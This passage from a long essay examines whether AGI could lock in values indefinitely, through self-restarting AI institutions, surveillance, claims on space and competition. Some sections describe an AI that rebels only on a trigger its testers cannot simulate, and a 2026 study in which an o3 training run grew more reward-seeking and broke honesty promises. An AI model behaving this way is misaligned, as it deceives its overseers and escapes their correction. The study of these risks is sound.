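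An institution could limit drift by restarting its original mind, which has learned nothing since the founding. It would still have to tell this mind about the case to be decided, and the explanation might influence the verdict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting many copies and giving each the evidence and arguments in a different order. If the verdicts depended on the order, something irrelevant would be affecting them. The institution could also give a less informed copy an accurate summary of what a better informed copy wanted to do. If the plan broke a rule that the less informed copy never wanted broken, the better informed copy would probably have drifted.

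The rest of the staff would not need to understand the goals perfectly, as long as they wanted whatever the original mind would decide and asked when they were unsure. An AI with a routine job could return to a tested state every day. A researcher that needed years of experience could work under supervisors that spent less time on the subject but had to approve every new design.

Before trusting an AI, the institution could test its loyalty in thousands of simulated crises. But some situations can't be simulated. For example, an AI might plan to rebel only after seeing the factors of a number too large for its testers to factor. To catch it, supervisors would have to work out its intentions from its internal activity, or watch it closely whenever something happened that no test could have included. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a determined institution could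 eventually build AGI transparent enough to supervise in this way. They also warn that constant resets and tests could be a moral catastrophe if AI systems have interests of their own, though this might not stop an unscrupulous founder.

These methods would also block changes that many people would welcome. If an institution founded in 1700 had started with minds that approved of slavery, every restart would have restored that opinion. An institution that feared drift enough could ban philosophical inquiry, or even all technological and social change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that if moral reflection always led to much the same conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different goals forever.

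### Keeping rivals from arising

Even with loyal staff, the institution would need to keep outsiders from overthrowing it. It would have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its economic or military strength, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control, where they could grow into a threat.

In the most extreme form of surveillance, an AI would watch each person at all times. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 per person per year. *AGI and Lock-in* cites estimates that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade at those rates would bring the annual cost per person to between $300 and $15,000, and a society with AGI would probably be much richer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think far less surveillance would probably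 be enough.

They are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A hack that worked on one of the institution's systems might work on all of them, however far apart they were. It might also do more harm in a world with one central power than in a world with many powers.

Alien civilisations are the other exception, since they might be just as powerful when the institution first met them. The models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite suggest that this is probably billions of years away. If one institution controlled a whole group of galaxies by the time the expansion of space isolated it, about 150 billion years from now, it would never face outsiders again. Until then, an institution could also spread through space without losing its goals if each expedition carried the same stored mind and the same procedure for settling any differences that developed. (This assumes that other settlers couldn't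 seize its star systems, which depends on whether territory in space is easier to hold than to take.)

### What technological maturity would add

New technology has often changed which values prosper. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. At technological maturity, there would be no new inventions to cause such changes.

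Physical limits support this part of the argument because they mean hardware can only improve so far. Once everyone's computers run as efficiently as the laws of nature allow, nobody can overturn the established order by building a faster one. The same should eventually be true of engines and explosives.

But discoveries could continue after hardware reaches its physical limits. The faster algorithm for 3-SAT that AI systems found in 2026 didn't require a better chip, and a civilisation whose computers had reached the Landauer limit a million years earlier could still make a discovery like it. New ideologies, new ways of organising people and cyberattacks don't depend on better hardware either, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure of the institution's defences against cyberattacks. Their definition of maturity covers all useful discoveries, including social ones, but we can't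 use physics to work out a date by which all of them will have been made.

MacAskill replies that useful discoveries would become rarer as researchers explored more of what is possible, so upheavals would slow down well before technological maturity. He also expects advanced AI to forecast events much better than people can, so rulers would rarely lose power by mistake. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution might not need to wait for maturity, because a new technology would have to favour a weak group's values by an enormous margin for that group to defeat an opponent with unlimited numbers of loyal AI systems. That seems plausible for most inventions, but the argument would work equally well without a limit on computing. The physical cap therefore contributes less to lock-in than it first appears to, and the institution's dominance contributes more.

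### Long lives and designed successors

MacAskill adds several ways people could keep their own values in power, one of which is to avoid dying. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate his personality, and then filling every position in the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

The evidence on how much rulers' deaths matter to regimes is mixed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report that Bryan Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggested that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. So an immortal ruler would also need loyal AI staff to stay in power.

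People who die could still pass on their goals by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and parents might also be able to choose the preferences of their biological children. A dictator whose citizens were designed to sincerely love the regime would not need to spy on them. Free societies might also entrench their values unintentionally. MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die, and suggests that moral progress may also need new people whose opinions nobody has shaped too heavily. If every generation designed the next to share its morals, that source of progress might disappear.

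People might also redesign themselves. A believer could make their faith immune to evidence. Someone who altered their own mind to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, would never want to undo the change.

MacAskill thinks that concentrated power would make lock-in more likely. A dictator might later reflect and give up power, but would face no critics and no pressure to justify anything. Two countries could also lock in a treaty without a dictator by building their armies and police forces from AI systems that obey it, provided that each could inspect the other's. Advanced AI could also let a country bind itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would harm the country.

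### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could build this system in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that can at first secure its power for only ten years, but uses that time to develop the means to stay in power for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this process "lock-in escape velocity".

After 17 such stages, the government would have lasted 1.3 million years. Its chance of lasting that long depends on how quickly its risk falls. If every stage carried a 10% chance of losing power, the government would probably fall, with only about a 17% chance of surviving all 17 stages. If the risk started at 10% and halved each time, its chance would be about 81%. Escape velocity therefore requires each stage to be much safer than the one before, even though it is twice as long.

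Because of this process, the decisive moment could come before the technology for permanent lock-in exists. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity, and he suggests that the American founders might turn out to have done so. Their constitution has preserved some liberal values for more than two centuries, and if the United States built the first AGI-run institutions around them, those values might last indefinitely.

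### How confident the proponents are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that an institution could preserve detailed information about its goals and that a dominant institution could prevent disruption. They are less certain that anyone could align AGI and keep it aligned. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every possible source of drift.

They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because that would require no progress. An institution willing to give up growth and invention could avoid most of the situations that might change its values. Stability for trillions of years would require space travel and surviving events that nobody can foresee. Setting aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They suggest that more doubtful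 readers assign at least a 20% probability to such a society being feasible.

None of these figures is a forecast that lock-in will happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they could not later change. They expect the cost to be a much smaller obstacle than getting powerful groups to agree.

People might have several reasons to try to keep an institution's goals fixed for this long. If AGI made wars and political upheavals happen many times faster, human leaders would need a much more stable world just to stay in power, or stay alive, for a normal lifetime. Making that stability last longer might then take little extra effort. Some people would want stability for good reasons, such as preserving human rights or making sure that nobody ever uses a weapon able to destroy civilisation. An institution could allow change through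 voting or moral reflection and prevent it in every other way.

### Whether such an institution would decay

Hanson reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that a mind that never dies may still change its values. Firms, cities and nations can live for centuries, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep changing it until it becomes unusable. Hanson also doubted that an AI's values would sit in a separate part of its mind, unaffected by what it learned.

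In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a world government would decay as software does, and leaves the question open. Each new feature or change of hardware forces programmers to make adjustments, which tie together parts of the program that used to be separate. Later changes then affect more parts and take more work. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but programmers eventually throw away almost every large system and start again. Laws also become more tangled over time, and the Roman emperor Justinian had to order a simplification of his. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with only a few firms innovate less, and empires rise and fall.

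These examples are good evidence that immortality alone does not keep values stable. They are weaker evidence against the scheme that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose in *AGI and Lock-in*, which assumes that individual AI systems might drift. Programs decay because people keep modifying them to suit a changing world, and restarting a tested copy removes the modifications. A stagnant institution would have little to adapt to. Drift would be a much greater danger during a technological boom, when the institution would have to keep updating its systems and would itself be new and untested.

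Decay can also make a system rigid long before it collapses. A tangled legal code is hard to change, which may suit a ruler who wants nothing to change. Old firms and empires usually disappeared because competitors replaced them, and a world government would have no competitors. Hanson mentions that the rate at which firms die does not seem to depend on their age, which suggests that organisations don't always become more fragile as they grow old.

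Hanson has since become more worried about a competent world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he thinks that a world government using present methods would probably not last long, but admits that he had missed the danger of a competent one with bad goals. He considers futarchy, his own proposal to choose policies by using betting markets to predict which ones would best achieve agreed goals. A futarchy whose goals were to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals while humanity lived comfortably but gradually headed towards extinction.

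In the 2022 review, Hanson also doubted that anyone could take over the world in the first place. He thought this could happen only in Bostrom's scenario, in which one AI improves itself extremely fast, and he considered that unlikely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this objection by supposing that most great powers agree to create the institution, but such an agreement may be just as unlikely. Hanson added that rival aliens would arrive in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last for ever. But even a million years would be more than a hundred times longer than recorded history.

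### Whether competition would keep the future open

Holden Karnofsky wrote a series arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and listed lock-in among the series' weakest points. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He finds it easy to see how technology could remove death, natural disasters and the disorder that governments can't control, but he sees no particular reason why it should stop societies from attacking one another.

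He suggests several ways military competition might still end. The first country to automate research could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries within months. The great powers might fear this enough to divide up the galaxy by treaty. Attacks might also become too costly or risky to attempt.

Karnofsky thinks that if competition continued, its results might be predictable, because the most aggressive and hardest-working groups would tend to take over. The remaining possibility is that the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately prevent both lock-in and unlimited competition. He argues that if events this century decide which of these futures we get, that alone could make it the most important century.

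Karnofsky may be right about the century, but his argument doesn't fully support Premise 5, the claim that choices made around the arrival of AGI will shape how people use most reachable resources. If those choices kept many options open, they would matter a great deal, but later generations would decide how to use the resources.

Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in. But he points out that a society has to keep rejecting lock-in to avoid it, and may need only a few years to make it permanent if it ever wants it. If people could live as software and think much faster than we do, a society might have many opportunities to change course before 2100.

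### What current AI shows about setting goals

The mechanism depends on developers being able to give an AI the goals they intend, and recent experiments suggest that this is hard. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which rewarded good results and included no safety training. The aim was to find out whether the model was learning to do what its developers wanted or to get high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers.

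Researchers trained two copies of the model on false documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finished tasks. Both copies then did coding tasks that forced a choice between finishing the job and keeping a promise to be honest. Late in the training run, the copy whose documents said the grader rewards finishing tasks broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. Earlier in training the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's behavior had come to depend much more on what the documents said the grader rewards.

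An AI that seeks good marks from a grader behaves the same as one that shares its developers' goals, as long as the grader rewards the right things. An institution could test both for years and see no difference. This matters for lock-in because the difference would appear once no grader had power over them, as would be the case for an AI that ruled the world.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a LessWrong user called vigji later repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after a similar kind of training, but did not find the effect. Training with rewards therefore doesn't always increase a model's focus on its grader, and nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says that discussion of why some traits spread during training still relies mostly on qualitative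 arguments, and proposes a way to measure the pressures that spread them.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) found that training a model to follow one value also changes how strongly it follows others. The model's internal activity predicted these side effects better than written descriptions of the values did. An institution that wanted to preserve a complicated set of goals would therefore have reason to study the stored mind's internal activity as well as its written constitution.

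*Drift No More?* (2025) found that models drift from a user's instructions during long conversations, but the drift levels off, and simple reminders of the goal reduce it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told AI agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, then pressured them to do something else. Recent models kept to the goal well, but they often drifted when given the records of weaker agents that had already drifted. An institution that restarted its original mind and gave it the case files of a corrupted predecessor might have the same problem.

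These experiments tested models on tasks far shorter than a human career, let alone a million years. The models' developers were also competing with one another, and had far less time and money than a dominant institution could spend on the problem. The results are therefore weak evidence about what might eventually be feasible. They are more relevant to the years around the arrival of AGI, when developers may have to rely on methods not much better than the ones used for these models.

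Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if those methods fail, AI systems with goals nobody intended are more likely to rule the world than human politics is to continue as before. They don't discuss whether such systems could build stable institutions of their own.

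## Who would claim resources in space, and whether they would keep them

An AI-run institution could lock in humanity's goals only if it had power over everyone. Early choices could also last without such a ruler if people divided the resources of space once and every owner kept their share. Because those resources are finite, latecomers could then get some only by purchase, inheritance or gift. This second route requires that somebody can claim a large part of the reachable universe and that nobody can easily take it from them.

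### Sending probes to every galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could launch probes to every galaxy within range. The Sun would take six hours to supply the energy for the most demanding version of the plan.

To collect that energy, robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They would use the power to mine the planet, turn its metal into thin mirrors and put these in orbit around the Sun. The mirrors would then supply power for more mining. Even if each batch of mirrors took five years to make and position, the robots would use up Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

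Magnetic launchers would then fire probes straight at the target galaxies. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that can turn an asteroid into copies of itself and other equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as one gram and uses sunlight to build a tree that makes more acorns.

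The launcher can't help a probe to stop, so the probe needs its own rocket. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it must start with:

starting mass ÷ delivered mass = e^(artanh(v/c)/s)

Here v is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and s is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of c. Armstrong and Sandberg put s at about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. Because s divides the exponent, a weak rocket becomes hopeless at high speeds. A fission rocket that stops 30 grams from half the speed of light weighs 31 tonnes at the start, but one that stops them from 99% would have to weigh more than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each kind of rocket with a suitable speed:

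| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within range | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These totals include only bright galaxies. Range drops steeply at lower launch speeds because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light gets only about a quarter as far as light would.

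On arrival, the replicator would build its own ring of mirrors and send probes to all the stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every star.

### Which steps are unproven

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and to automate any task. Nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, taken a planet apart, fired a spacecraft at a large fraction of the speed of light, or kept any device working for millions of years.

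The replicator might also be much heavier than an acorn. A machine designed in detail in 1980 would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself. Launching machines that heavy would take the Sun's entire output for about 900 to 11,000 years, depending on the rocket, which is still short compared with the journey.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of their plan. If a fission rocket got half as much energy from its fuel as they assume, each probe would have to be about 300 times heavier. The whole launch would still use less than a week of the Sun's output.

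Dust could be a bigger problem. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a grain of about a trillionth of a kilogram releases as much energy as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can fold up to a cross-section of one square centimetre, and calculate that about one in 31 would then reach the farthest galaxies. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise the number from 31 per galaxy to about 700 trillion. They conclude that leaving the Local Group would then be hard. That seems true for the fastest probes, but by the same formula, about a thousand of the slower ones per galaxy would be enough.

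The plan might fail because some step is impossible, but it is unlikely to fail for lack of energy. Even a thousandfold error would only turn six hours into about eight months.

### What a head start is worth

A group that launched later could arrive first if its probes were slightly faster. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, and a probe travelling at 99.01% of the speed of light would take about 255 fewer years to get there than one travelling at 99%.

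A head start within the solar system could be worth much more. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured most of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, and could presumably also decide who was allowed to launch probes.

Such a group might claim distant galaxies even if it had no use for them. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant power could send "police probes" everywhere to stop dissidents or criminals from escaping to places where nobody could ever catch them. It might also want to make sure no other civilisation got there first.

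### Three ways to divide the stars

MacAskill argues in his 2025 Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence that the first division of space could last indefinitely if star systems are defence-dominant, meaning that they are much easier to hold than to take. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage on Earth, but only until someone invented a way around them. At technological maturity, there would be no more such inventions. Owners might sell or give away some of their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

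MacAskill considers three ways of making that first division. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the resources would go to whichever groups had the most power when settlement began. Those groups would need fast probes, a great deal of energy and nobody able to stop them. A group that led for only a few years could gain a permanent advantage.

An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Others could still benefit if the seller shared the proceeds, but nobody owns the stars now, so people would first have to agree on who could sell them.

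The third possibility is that people agree to divide resources according to some principle. Equal shares of the 20 billion galaxies that light could reach would give everyone alive today more than two. The result would depend on who was entitled to a share. If only living humans were, future people and AI systems would depend on the generosity of the first owners. MacAskill warns that a principled procedure could also go badly if its principles were mistaken.

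Defence dominance helps first claims more than it helps auctions or treaties. If settlers are hard to dislodge, so are those who take a galaxy that an auction or treaty gave to somebody else. Auctions and treaties would therefore need a way to stop unauthorised probes before they arrived.

### Whether defenders would have the advantage

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who says he is not a physicist, argues in detail that defenders would mostly have the advantage in space warfare. He imagines a war between two civilisations, one controlling the whole Milky Way and the other all of Andromeda. Neither has anything useful left to invent.

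Wiblin, who presented the analysis in 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says an attacker would have three kinds of weapon. The first is a laser powered by stars across the galaxy. It could destroy a planet in a fraction of a second, and it would give no warning because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The laser could therefore hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but not habitats that keep changing course at random.

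The second weapon is a heavy projectile travelling at nearly the speed of light. It can steer towards a moving target, but the defender may see it coming. If it travels a distance d at speed v, the longest possible warning is d/v − d/c, which is about 280,000 years for a projectile crossing from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light. Space is so empty that the defender could make the projectile miss by pushing it sideways with a laser, without having to destroy it.

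The third weapon is an invasion fleet. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's main objection to fleets, which is that the launch has to accelerate the fuel they will brake with. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket that brakes from 80% of the speed of light starts out about 450,000 times as heavy as its cargo. Its exhaust would also be visible for thousands of years.

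Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually spend more on the war than the conquered galaxy was worth. An attacker that hated the defender might fight anyway, and a young civilisation that had not yet spread out would be much easier to destroy.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review, finds serious mistakes in the argument that defenders have the advantage, but concludes that they probably still do. Correcting one mistake helps the defender. A laser beam spreads as it travels, making a spot of radius 1.22λL/D, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror. With near-infrared light and a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, the spot at Andromeda's distance would have a radius of about 30 million kilometres, far too wide to do much damage to a planet. Correcting another mistake helps the attacker, because deflecting a million-tonne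 projectile would take about 10^20 joules, so a small nudge would not be enough. Still, launching that projectile at 90% of the speed of light would take about a million times as much energy.

The review also objects that Millidge assumed two equally strong sides, which largely guarantees a stalemate. Real opponents would probably be unequal. If attack takes a million times as many resources as defence, moderate inequality makes little difference, but that ratio applies only to a single projectile aimed at a prepared defender.

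There is also a gap between Millidge's war and MacAskill's argument. Millidge considered galaxies, whereas MacAskill's claim is about star systems, which can be half a million times closer together. The same formulas give very different results at that distance:

| | Between galaxies (2.5 million light years) | Between neighbouring stars (4 light years) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | 280,000 years | 5 months |
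| Longest warning at 99% of light speed | 25,000 years | 2 weeks |
| Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | 5 million years | 8 years |
| Radius of the laser spot from a 1,000-kilometre mirror | 30 million kilometres | 50 kilometres |

A defender could still dodge, and sending mass would still take far more resources than deflecting it. But distance protects a star system from its neighbours much less than it protects a galaxy. The case for defence dominance therefore looks fairly strong for whole galaxies and much weaker for star systems within one. Borders between galaxies might last even if control of the stars inside them often changed.

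Attackers might also not need a fleet. If a 30-gram replicator can settle an empty galaxy, one that landed unnoticed in an occupied galaxy could start building weapons there. Wiblin describes this as ideal for the attacker. The defender would have to watch an entire galaxy for objects the size of an acorn, even while under attack.

Closer to Earth, attackers may already have the advantage. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours the side that seizes the initiative, and that the best defence is an immediate counterattack. Kleitz writes about present-day states, whose satellites and bases are close together and follow predictable orbits. If states fought over the solar system before anyone left it, whoever struck first might decide how the galaxies were first divided.

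### Rules that have to travel with the probes

The distances that protect settlers from attack also make it hard to enforce laws against them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if somebody conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and respond, and would have little reason to make the effort. Someone on Earth who made a bargain with a partner in Andromeda could keep their side of it for two million years before learning that the partner had cheated.

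Forethought worries that self-governing settlements could cause harm even if none could conquer another. They might waste resources racing to launch more and faster probes, create suffering on an enormous scale, or destroy everyone else, for example by triggering a change in the vacuum of space that spreads at the speed of light, if physics allows such a thing. Forethought expects that, among so many star systems, some would eventually cause at least one of these harms, even if each was very unlikely to.

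Forethought therefore proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI, called a nightwatchman, which would always be powerful enough to overrule the settlers. It would enforce a short list of rules against seizing other people's property, destroying the universe and causing astronomical suffering. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. The settlers could govern themselves in everything else.

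This would be easier under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan than if settlers spread from star to star, as is usually imagined. Probes would go straight to their targets, so only two or three rounds of copying would separate the last settlement from Earth, and the rules would have few chances to change.

Forethought acknowledges that its proposal would be a form of lock-in. A bad rule could spread to every galaxy, and a fault shared by all the nightwatchmen would put every settlement at risk. Legitimate authorities could send corrections, but these would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. Corrections sent more than about four billion years from now would never reach the farthest galaxies on Armstrong and Sandberg's list, and the probes bound for those galaxies would still be travelling then. Forethought suggests delaying departure until people have thought carefully about the rules, and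 says it would probably oppose the proposal if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only those rules.

### Other civilisations

However people from Earth divide up space, they might eventually reach regions that another civilisation has claimed. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when humanity might meet "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

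Hanson and colleagues start from the idea that life has to pass several very unlikely steps to reach our level. If there are n such steps, the chance of passing them all within a time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most civilisations should therefore appear far in the future, on planets around small, long-lived stars, and humanity seems strangely early. They explain this by supposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which a civilisation like ours could no longer arise. They also infer that grabby civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because we would probably see slower ones.

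With these assumptions, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The upper figure is about 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies that light from Earth could reach. If these estimates are right, decisions about AI could shape how people use an enormous territory for hundreds of millions of years, but other civilisations would hold nearly all of what Premise 5 counts as reachable.

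The estimate depends on treating humanity as typical of how grabby civilisations begin. Humanity would also not be early if there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed suitable for advanced life for more than 50 billion years. Separately, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. We see no such probes, so civilisations that expand may be very rare, which would leave more resources for ours.

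They may also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that if machines expand quietly, failing to see a frontier is weaker evidence that no expansion is under way. Armstrong and Sandberg think claiming the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than claiming it openly.

### Space law and current proposals

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, whether by declaring sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. It has no procedure for dividing star systems. MacAskill says it is also unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. The United States takes a permissive view and since 2015 has allowed its companies to own and sell the resources they extract. MacAskill notes that the treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the others were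 an afterthought, although the rest of the solar system contains vastly more resources than the Moon.

Even the Moon lacks settled rules. A 2025 workshop summary by CGSR, a security research centre at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, warned that it was increasingly likely that China would land people there by 2030 and the United States would not. It recommended that the United States develop a clear vision of a lunar legal order that balances security, commerce and science.

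MacAskill mainly proposes delaying large claims to resources in space. Countries could ban them, require international approval, or agree on limits that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. Few governments would object to such a clause today, because they don't expect anyone to make the journey soon. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* likewise suggests that agreement may be easiest on questions that aren't urgent. It also estimates that fewer than five people study space governance with the very long term in mind.

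MacAskill would also make any early agreement explicitly temporary. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A similar nine-year wait before launching probes would put about 27 of 20 billion galaxies out of reach. The harder problem is making sure that everyone waits, since a group that broke the agreement might be able to keep whatever it took.

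## Whether competition or moral reflection would undo early choices

A group could claim a galaxy, keep it for ever, and still end up using it much as any other owner would have. Civilisation may reach the same outcome whatever goals people start with. If it does, Premise 5 is false, because those starting goals make no lasting difference.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists five long-run futures: near-certain extinction, evolution towards reproducing as much as possible, moral agreement on one goal, permanent unpredictability, and a future where many different societies could each last for millions or trillions of years. Early choices decide the outcome only in the last of these. If extinction were merely likely, choices that reduced the risk would still matter a great deal. Competition and moral reflection are a more direct threat to Premise 5, because humanity could survive for trillions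 of years and still reach the same end from almost any starting point.

### How competition could decide what settlers want

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who spread from star to star. Small craft called seeds land at an "oasis" such as a star, build an economy there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to arrive gets each one. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, that the settlers want different things, and that each colony is free to act on its own preferences.

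Suppose a colony grows for a time s before launching, and its seeds then travel a distance x at speed v. Ignoring the time a seed needs to stop, each generation takes T = s + x/v, and the frontier advances at a speed of x/T. A longer wait gives the colony more resources to spend on seeds, while faster or longer flights destroy more of them. The expected number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is:

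G = R/(C × A)

Here R is the resources the colony has left for seeds after building its launcher, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that must be launched for one to survive. The fastest strategy settlers can sustain maximizes x/T while keeping G at 1 or above.

At the frontier, G, the average number of seeds from each colony that survive to found new ones, ends up at exactly 1. If G were 2, some colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, accept heavier losses, and pull ahead to become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1, however many seeds each colony launches.

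Hanson can also calculate how many resources these settlers would put into sturdier seeds. Suppose a seed runs the same risk of destruction in every light year, and only one in a trillion survives the trip. Halving the risk per light year raises the survival rate to one in a million, so a colony should be willing to put up to a million times as many resources into each seed.

A group that spends part of its resources on art will travel slightly more slowly and find the best places taken. After enough generations, the only people left at the frontier will be those whose goals happen to make them spread as fast as possible, whatever the founders wanted. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks.

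The advantage can be very small. Suppose two groups start with 99% and 1% of the colonies at the frontier, and colonies in the smaller group found 1% more successors in each generation. After n generations, the smaller group's share is 1.01^n/(99 + 1.01^n):

| Generations | Smaller group's share of the frontier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 1.03% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 462 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |

If each generation travelled 100 light years, a thousand generations would cover about the width of the Milky Way. Early decisions might have given the larger group its 99% share, but that share only delays when the smaller group overtakes it. Even a group that started with one colony in a million would hold half of the frontier after about 1,400 generations.

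### How physical limits make competition more predictable

Hanson's later essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* used the model to describe some of our descendants a million years from now. Forecasts that far ahead are usually hopeless, because new inventions keep changing which strategies work. Hanson thinks we can make one only by assuming that our descendants have long since reached hard limits that we can already foresee. The best way to spread then stays the same long enough for selection to find it. The speed of light also matters, because the farther a government is behind the frontier, the less it can reward or punish the people there.

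According to Premise 2, the same limits lead to nearly the opposite conclusion, because upheavals fade as invention slows, which should help a society keep its goals. But rapid invention may also allow societies to keep inefficient customs today, since the conditions that make a custom a disadvantage may change before competition can eliminate it. At technological maturity, a small disadvantage could add up for millions of years.

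In Hanson's model, frontier settlers live hard lives with few luxuries, though he thinks they could still find value and happiness. He estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants at that time. That is high enough to take the model seriously, but it is much weaker than a prediction that competition will decide how people use most reachable resources.

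### Assadi's three ways to prevent it

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers competition more generally and defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad.

The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical example. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers were driven away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they replaced, so most people would probably have rejected the change if they had been given the choice.

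Competition seems weaker today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though Assadi thinks this makes them poorer. But Assadi warns that the freedom to make such choices may be temporary. People can keep inefficient customs partly because they live far above subsistence, and population growth could eventually bring them back to it once output stops growing.

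Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. It would have to last, however, because one that collapsed after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

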